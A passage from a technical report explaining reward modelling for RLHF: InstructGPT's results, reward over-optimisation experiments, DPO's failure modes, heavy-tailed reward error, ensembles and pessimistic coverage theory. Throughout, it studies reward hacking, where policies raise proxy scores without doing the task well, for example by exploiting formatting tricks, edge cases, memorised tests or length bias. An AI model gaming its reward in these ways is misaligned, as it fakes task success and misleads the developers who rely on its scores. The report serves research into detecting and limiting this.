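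Without the γ term, which mixes in pretraining text, the policy did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising β did not fully fix this and lowered the reward a lot. Setting γ = 27.8 recovered most of the lost performance and lowered the reward only a little. Because of this added term, the closed-form policy describes the earlier part of the objective, not exactly the full objective used for the final InstructGPT models.

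### What worked and where errors entered

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. They also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on written answers. This last result best measures what the comparisons and PPO added, because much of the gain over GPT-3 could have come from the written answers alone.

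On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that request, and it was no less biased. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it about as strongly as those who had. Training the largest policy took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

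Some of the remaining mistakes came from what the annotators had been told to reward. During training, their instructions put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but the final evaluation reversed that order. The instructions also favoured humility, and the team suspected that this was why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Fitting the reward model more precisely would have preserved this error, since the preference for hedging was in the labels. Most comparisons also had only one annotator, which made it hard to find cases where people disagreed.

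The choice of prompts and responses also caused problems. Few training prompts contained a false assumption, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. Most of the compared responses came from models trained only on written answers, and fewer came from PPO policies. As in the Pong experiment, the reward model therefore had less evidence about the kind of response that PPO would later produce. Collecting another batch of comparisons from the latest policy can reduce this problem, but does not correct misguided instructions.

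### What developers use in 2026

InstructGPT used one fitted reward model for every kind of prompt. Recent technical reports describe several reward sources, chosen according to whether the answer can be checked.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check answers in place of a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got its rewards from rules that test whether an answer is correct and in the required format, and whether code runs properly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this substantially reduces reward hacking, meaning high scores earned without doing the task well, but notes that models can still exploit formatting tricks, edge cases and memorised tests. A rule has no fitting error, but it can still be a poor measure of what developers want.

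Preference-trained reward models are still used where there is no such check. A clear example is in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun. Its developers use rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and another model to verify answers in science and mathematics. For other tasks, they use a generative reward model, a language model that typically writes an assessment before giving its verdict. This one compares each response with a fixed reference answer. The developers train it on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like InstructGPT's, which keeps the Bradley-Terry form even though the model no longer outputs a simple score.

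Using the chance of beating a fixed answer as the reward also changes how much an error matters. In the three-answer example, suppose B is the fixed answer. The fitted scores of 1.00 for A and 1.69 for C become win probabilities of 0.73 and 0.84, so C's lead shrinks from 0.69 to 0.11. At β = 0.1, the best policy for these rewards produces C 39% of the time instead of 99.6%. C still ranks first, and correct margins shrink too, so the change is partly equivalent to choosing a larger β. But it also caps how much any one response can gain from being overrated.

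*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI, describes a combination of rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models for general tasks, and calls the generative models harder to exploit but noisier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a single score to a complete answer. Such a model need not be a Bradley-Terry fit, because developers can also train it on answers marked right or wrong.

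For longer tasks, developers often have a language model grade against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *AgentOmnia* (2026) grades each attempt by an AI agent with a rule, a rubric or both, and uses a model's judgement when a rule fails to run. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its reward gives a model grader nine times the weight of a rule-based check. The developers include the check to limit exploitation of the grader.

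One argument for rubrics is that they make the reward easier to inspect. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry training produces an opaque score that is inherently prone to reward hacking. Human preferences can still shape the rubric, however. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the rubric-writing model earns reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the rubric writer and the judge. A readable rubric makes it easier to notice that the grader rewards length or hedging, but the comparisons behind it can have the same gaps and biases as InstructGPT's.

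Other developers keep the two stages but replace the human labels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several stronger models grade sample responses against a rubric, and a smaller grader learns to reproduce their median grades. The policy then trains on the smaller grader's scores. Taking the median reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but not of a mistake that most models share.

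These examples come largely from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so they may not represent the whole industry. They do suggest that Liu and colleagues' description of two-stage training as the standard framework needs qualifying, because developers often don't fit a reward model for tasks with checkable answers. If developers do train a grader and then freeze it, the earlier loss formula still applies to KL-penalised training, because it depends on the errors in the scores and not on how the developers obtained them.

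## The synthetic gold-reward experiments on over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues found that their summaries got worse when they trained too hard against a frozen reward model. Finding out when the decline starts, and what delays it, requires measuring the true reward at many points in many training runs, which would be very expensive with human labellers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They treated its scores as the true reward, fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to its preference labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then compute both the proxy score and the gold score at every step.

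### A reward model in place of people

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A GPT-3 policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of responses to prompts like those used for InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team used 90,000 to fit the proxies and the rest to test them. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among people. The team then shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

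The experiments used two methods to optimise against the proxies. One was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Here are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

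| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples the proxy picked the right answer, but with a hundred it picked the tornado answer instead. Gold scores vary this erratically on single questions, but their average over many questions follows a smooth curve. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge answer. The experiments therefore measure how proxies depart from a larger reward model, but not the additional gap between that model and human judgement.

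### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence has a formula. Rank all the policy's possible responses by proxy score and let u be the fraction that score below the chosen one. Picking the best of n makes a response at rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

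KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9, so d is 2.4. The average gold score R then followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to each proxy's results. The paper calls them α and β, but this report uses β for the penalty weight. A larger a means more gain from early optimisation, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline.

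With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, or n of about 148, where the gold score is a²/(4b) = 1. Choosing from four responses gives a gold score of 0.64 and choosing from 60,000 gives 0.66, so the extra computation adds almost nothing, because the score falls once n passes about 148. At d = 4, or about 24 million samples, the gold score is back to zero.

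The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d. It then declines more gently than the best-of-n curve, returning to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance instead of twice.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. The team chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula only by fitting it to the early part of existing runs and extrapolating to the rest. That formula also cannot hold near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

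PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n picks only among the starting policy's responses, whereas PPO builds each step on the last one. KL values therefore aren't comparable between the two methods, and a safe limit found for one won't carry over to the other. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL made the methods look much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

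### Why the error grows

A response's proxy score is r̂ = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. Suppose that r and e vary independently across the policy's responses, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average error over all responses is then zero, but the highest proxy score among 100 responses averages about 3.5, and on average half of that is error. Choosing high scores favours responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, even though the reward model is no worse than before.

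Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true reward r and the error e are independent and normally distributed, the share of any increase in the proxy score that reflects true reward is Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)). That share is always positive, so this effect would make the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't explain why the true reward falls.

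The closed-form policy from the second stage shows what is needed. As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity f changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f and r̂ over the policy's current responses. Setting f to e and then to r gives

rate of change of the mean error = Var(e) + Cov(r, e),

rate of change of the mean true reward = Var(r) + Cov(r, e).

If the errors are independent of the true reward, the covariance is zero and both averages rise. The true reward falls only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh Var(r), which happens when the policy's worse responses have the most inflated scores.

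The three-answer example reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. C is both the worst answer and the overrated one. Under the reference policy C is rare, and the mean true reward changes at a rate of +0.06, so a little optimisation helps. At β = 2 the mean has risen from 0.35 to 0.36. By β = 1 the policy gives C a quarter of the time, the rate is −0.16 and the mean has fallen to 0.31.

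In a language model, such errors can arise when the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was fitted to. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after length stops helping. They call this extremal Goodhart and think it causes most of the decline, although their experiments did not isolate it.

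### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. With 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the constants changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore mostly delayed and softened the decline in gold reward.

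More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for having too little. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684 and no improvement in gold score, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score.

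Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, though the team tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The KL penalty result raises the most doubt about standard practice, which uses the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In these runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, but ending the run early would have done the same. At a given distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores.

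This result fits the closed-form solution, in which β sets how far the policy moves along a path determined by the scores. Changing β therefore doesn't change the errors in the scores. Stopping early still helps if the trainer knows when to stop, but the proxy score doesn't show when the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

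### DPO over-optimises too

DPO still over-optimises, even though it never uses a reward model to score new responses, which is the step where the policies in these experiments went wrong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. All three losses depend on m, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO uses −log σ(m), which always favours a larger m. IPO uses (m − 1)², which penalises m for being above or below 1. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops pushing m up once it reaches 1.

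The team trained Pythia open language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They tried seven values of β for each size and each of three losses, making 63 combinations, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate first rose and then fell. With 256 posts, chance moves a win rate by about 3 percentage points, so small differences between runs mean little, but the same rise and fall appeared for all three losses. The team also found it for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

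The decline often began early. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse while their KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models over-optimised almost at once. IPO declined less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, which suggests that DPO gets worse partly because it lets m grow without limit. That can't be the only cause, because SLiC stops pushing m up once it reaches 1 and did about as badly as DPO.

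Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to their win rates. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the curve. The data therefore do not show that DPO follows the curve's logarithmic form in particular.

DPO can go wrong even though it has no separate reward model, because its loss covers only the responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equally often, and the data contain two comparisons between those two, with each preferred once. The loss is lowest for any policy that also gives these two equally often. This includes a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but also one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which nearly always gives a response that nobody judged. Both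 policies have the same loss, so which one DPO produces depends on the network and on how training proceeds.

A reward model's score for the third response is also a guess, but PPO then samples that response and applies a KL penalty to it. DPO never samples, so its training doesn't measure how much probability has moved to responses outside the data. To measure this shift, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison, where they could compute the probability of every possible sequence. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were in neither the comparison nor the demonstrations, although the DPO results varied a lot between repeats.

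The study did not include PPO, so it does not show which method is more affected by over-optimisation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained both on the same kind of summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, PPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 63% of the time and DPO's 44%. At 2.8 billion parameters, PPO's won 47% of the time and DPO's 65%, though that comparison rests on one run of each. DPO's results again got worse with longer training.

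### When a KL penalty cannot protect the true reward

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not help much in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of reward-model error it cannot help, because a policy can get an enormous score while staying almost identical to the reference policy.

The result depends on how often extreme scores occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that raises this chance to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 points of average score for a KL of only 0.15. Using more extreme scores reduces the KL needed. If the policy produces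 scores above one million once in 100,000 responses, it still gains at least 10 points, with a KL of 0.0003.

With a light tail this doesn't work. If the chance of a score exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, responses scoring above 1,000 are so rare that producing them 1% of the time requires a KL of about 10, and aiming for still higher scores does not reduce the KL required.

Now suppose that the error is heavy-tailed, so that the scores are too, while the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL. Because the KL is small and the true reward has a light tail, these policies' average true reward can't be noticeably higher than the reference policy's. This result holds for any β and does not require the errors to be independent of the true reward. The closed-form policy from the second stage does not exist in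 this case, because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely raise the score and the KL together. A real language model's responses are also limited in length, so there are finitely many possible responses and a maximum score. The result matters in practice only if some rare responses score high enough to make up for their rarity.

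They looked for such responses in open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, far too little to justify the resulting KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

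Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which the penalty works. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the average true reward without limit. Open reward models look light-tailed, yet policies trained against similar models over-optimise. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on the true reward, which would violate the independence condition.

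They show with an example that over-optimisation can occur even when the errors average out to zero. Let the true reward be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The score is then correct on average at every level of quality. But a very high score nearly always comes from a mediocre response with a lucky error, because excellent responses that score so high on merit are rarer. As the selected scores get higher, the average true reward of those responses returns to 0, the same as with no selection.

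A reward with an upper limit, such as the win probability in Step 3.5 Flash, rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Kwa and colleagues warn that a limit can introduce its own error where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Ensembles

Several groups have since used a gold model to test remedies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways. The first took the mean, and the second took the lowest score, so a low score from any one model was enough to give the response a low combined score. The third took the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the five scores,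 which lowers the combined score of responses that the models score differently.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In some experiments the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones (70% according to the paper's abstract). The team saw no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Using the plain mean led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one model's large overestimate can raise the mean.

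Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before over-optimising. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

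Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using a single reward model with three output layers. Under PPO, it led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models. Training it took one pass through the comparisons, compared with three for each separate model.

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models on the same labels from the same pretrained network, so if the data make long answers look better than they are, all five will probably overrate them and even the lowest score will be too high. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states in its full title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

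The lowest of five scores may also come from the model with the lowest arbitrary constant for that prompt, in which case it doesn't indicate uncertainty about the response. The gains suggest that the method worked despite this.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The original remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, and Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy showed what can happen without them. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate how much this should help. Suppose the developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons at the start of each. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, each contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

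R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k. At the distance where a single round peaks, its gold score is b·d, so four rounds covering the same distance would reach 1 + log 4 ≈ 2.4 times that score.

That is a large gain, but it is calculated rather than measured. The formula must fail for large k, because it predicts unlimited improvement as rounds get shorter, and it relies on the fitted curve near d = 0, where the curve is known to be wrong. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, although later comparisons may be harder to judge because the responses are better and more alike. Retraining also doesn't affect the part of the error captured by a, which comes from noise within the region that the comparisons cover.

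### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of retraining without new labels. Their starting point is that a reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, so the best fit depends on which responses it is fitted to. Suppose that quality rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line. The line slopes upwards if the training responses are mostly short and downwards if they are mostly long. The downward line is the right one for a policy that has started to write long responses. More data from the original policy would not help, because that policy writes mostly short responses, and the upward line is already the best fit to them.

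Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and π is the current one, the weight of a pair is

w = [π(y_w) / π₁(y_w)] × [π(y_l) / π₁(y_l)].

With these weights, the expected average loss over the old pairs equals the expected loss over pairs from the current policy. Given enough comparisons, the refitted model is therefore the best available for the responses the policy now gives. The number of comparisons needed grows with the largest weight, which can be very large when the policy has moved far from the one that produced the old pairs.

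They trained the policy for 100,000 responses, refitted the reward model, and repeated this. They also moved the KL penalty's reference to the current policy each time, reasoning that the new reward model is accurate around that policy. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three rounds won 74% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, against 63% for standard PPO trained on the same number of responses. These are averages over three runs, which varied by two or three points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate rose from 81% to 90%. On a chatbot dataset, each model gained only about three points. The procedure took 19% longer than PPO.

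The method changes several things at once, so the team tested them separately, in one run each:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for most of the improvement, and it has nothing to do with correcting the reward model. The refitting adds between one and four points, and one run per method is too few to be sure of a difference that small. (Simply lowering β in standard PPO helped as well, but not as much as the full method.)

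The weights also raise doubts about the explanation. Because the true weights vary so widely, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become 22,000 times more likely then counts only 1% more. The refitted reward model is trained on almost the same data as the original, so it is hard to see how the theory could explain much of the gain. The team did use the true weights in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where three rounds came close to the best possible policy while standard PPO stalled. This result supports the theory, but the setting is far simpler than language.

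Even perfect weights could not add information about responses that nobody compared. In a longer run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so it seemed to be levelling off. The method also needs the original policy's probability for every response, which developers often lack for public datasets.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, also reweight comparisons, but to counter reward models' bias towards longer responses. People chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one. The researchers estimate how much each training pair affects a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, including a hard set where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. They then reweight the pairs to raise accuracy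 on the hard set and train again.

For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the hard set rose from 42% to 57%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on an easy set, where the better-looking answer is also the right one, fell from 88% to 74%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This trade-off may be worthwhile, because a policy in training will exploit any preference the reward model has for length or formatting. But these figures measure how well the reward model ranks fixed answers. Gao and colleagues' experiments show why a policy trained against it also needs testing.

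## A well-fitted reward model that gives a bad policy

Collecting more comparisons and fitting the reward model better usually reduces over-optimisation, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, constructed a case where it doesn't. The reward model's average error shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, yet the policy that picks the highest-scoring answer stays well short of the best policy, because the comparisons poorly cover the answers it has to choose between.

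### What the error bound measures

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, η·φ(x, y), and that developers estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. For comparison i, let u_i be the difference between the two responses' features. The size of an error Δ = η̂ − η in the weights is

‖Δ‖_D = √[(1/n) Σ (Δ·u_i)²], summing over the n comparisons.

Since Δ·u_i is the error in the fitted margin for pair i, this norm is the root-mean-square margin error over the pairs that annotators compared. With probability at least 1 − δ,

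‖η̂ − η‖_D ≤ (C/γ)·√[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

where C is a fixed constant and γ depends on how large the margins can be. (The full version has a small extra term for features that no comparison involves.) Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. A similar bound holds when developers split rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, although fitting whole rankings at once uses the data more efficiently in the long run.

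The bound guarantees accuracy only on average, and only for pairs like those in the data. If one pair in 10,000 differs in some feature, the norm multiplies the squared error in that feature's weight by 1/10,000. If no pair differs in it, the weight can be wrong by any amount without affecting the norm.

The constant γ is 1 / (2 + e^M + e^−M), where M is the largest margin the model allows. It measures how much information a comparison gives about a margin of that size, and it falls from about 0.1 at M = 2 to about 1/22,000 at M = 10. With a margin of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred annotators would almost certainly all agree, and we could not tell from their votes whether the margin was 8, 10 or 20.

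According to Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, this kind of exponential dependence on the range of rewards affects all known methods that learn only from rankings. In their guarantee for DPO, the sufficient number of comparisons contains the factor exp(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. The factor is about 55 for R = 1 and about 485 million for R = 5. They avoid it by also recording a rating of how much better the preferred response is, which ordinary comparison data leave out, but the improvement depends on those ratings being reasonably accurate.

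### An accurate fit and a bad choice

The counterexample has four answers and two features that matter. Zhu and colleagues leave the features abstract. In this illustration, the first is an invented source, with a true weight of −1, and the second is a clear layout, with a true weight of 0.1. Annotators make n − 1 comparisons between the two answers that have an invented source, but only one between "invented source only" and "neither", however large n is.

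The answer with the invented source should lose that single comparison, but it wins with probability 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. If it wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on invented sources rises. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, so the weight on invented sources stops at about 1.36. The many other comparisons put the weight on layout close to its true value of 0.1.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted score | Cautious score |
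|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source, clear layout | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 |
| Invented source only | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear layout only | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A policy that picks the highest fitted score chooses the first answer and loses a full point compared with the best one. For large n, the average loss over both outcomes of the single comparison is therefore about 0.27. (Zhu and colleagues prove a more conservative figure of 0.1, with an argument that needs more than 500 comparisons.)

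With 10,000 comparisons, the reward model has a small root-mean-square margin error, typically about 0.03, even though its weight on invented sources is wrong by 2.36. In a held-out test set with the same mix of pairs, only about one comparison in 10,000 would reveal this error.

The design is artificial, since an ordinary dataset would eventually include more comparisons of the rare kind as it grew. But a large preference dataset probably has many features that only a few pairs isolate, and collecting more data from the same source adds evidence about them slowly.

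The example also shows that the data can cover an answer well without containing it. No annotator saw "clear layout only", but its score is correct because the comparisons between the first two answers determine the value of layout.

### Pessimism and its costs

Zhu and colleagues repair the policy by ranking answers on a lower confidence bound for the reward instead of the estimate. They consider every set of weights consistent with the data, within the error bound, and score a policy by the lowest reward any of them gives it. For a single answer, this means subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward, and the penalty is large when few comparisons bear on the answer's features.

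The table's last column subtracts 3/√m for a feature that m comparisons isolate, with n = 10,000. The weight on invented sources is based on one comparison, so both answers with an invented source lose 3 points. "Clear layout only" loses 0.03 and comes first, as it should. This penalty has the same purpose as the ensemble penalties in Coste and colleagues' experiments, but it depends on how many comparisons isolate each feature instead of on disagreement between models.

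The scores must be relative to a reference answer, here "neither". Without one, the method could penalise a feature that all the answers share. The value of such a feature can't be learned from comparisons, but it doesn't affect any margin either. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common set of features in the data as the reference.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the cautious policy depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers, but not on how well they cover bad answers. Theorists call this condition single-policy coverage. Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

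Pessimism can make the policy reject a good answer because its estimated reward is uncertain. With only 400 comparisons, the penalty on layout would be 0.15, so the policy would choose "neither" and give up 0.1 points. It would also have avoided invented sources if they had been rare but valuable.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. The 3 above is illustrative. The error bound, with C = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, gives a penalty of about 700 for a single comparison. At that level, the policy would choose "clear layout only" over "neither" only after about 50 million comparisons.

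The method is also hard to apply to a neural network, whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case, and their error bound for non-linear rewards contains a term that does not vanish with more data. They suggest that a KL penalty like InstructGPT's can serve a similar purpose.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Whether the KL penalty helps in the four-answer example depends on the reference policy. Suppose this policy gives all four answers equally often and β = 1. Optimising against the wrong fitted scores then raises the share of answers with an invented source from 50% to 80%, and the mean true reward falls from −0.45 to −0.74. The loss on the penalised objective is 0.60, and more comparisons in the same proportions would not reduce it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Reward Model Learning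 vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that poor coverage remains a problem for both two-stage training and DPO when neither uses pessimism.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that the problem is worse for DPO. They distinguish two conditions on the reference policy, which they assume also generated the compared responses. Global coverage requires that no possible policy give any response more than C times as often as the reference policy does. Because a policy could always give the same response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage applies the limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

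Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. The previous section described how DPO's loss can be equally low whether or not a policy moves probability to such a response. Here they assume something stronger, that DPO learns nearly correct rewards for the first two responses, both their overall level and the margin between them.

Suppose both implicit rewards are too low by 0.1. Each probability is then exp(−0.1/β) times its correct value. At β = 1 the two responses together still have 90% of the probability, but at β = 0.1 they have only 37%. The remaining 63% goes to the response that the reference policy never gives. The KL divergence is therefore infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity, even though the margin between the two compared responses is correct.

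In two-stage training, the closed-form policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so a zero probability stays zero. If all fitted scores lie between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues use this bound to prove that local coverage is enough for two-stage training, while DPO needs global coverage.

This difference depends on the limit on scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage training would also fail if the reward model could give the third response an infinite score. They consider the limit reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no similar limit. In practice, a language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence would be finite, though it could still be very large.

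On-policy samples matter here because the KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, which DPO never samples. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, extends DPO by sampling responses from the current policy and using them to penalise its KL divergence from the reference policy. These responses don't need labels.

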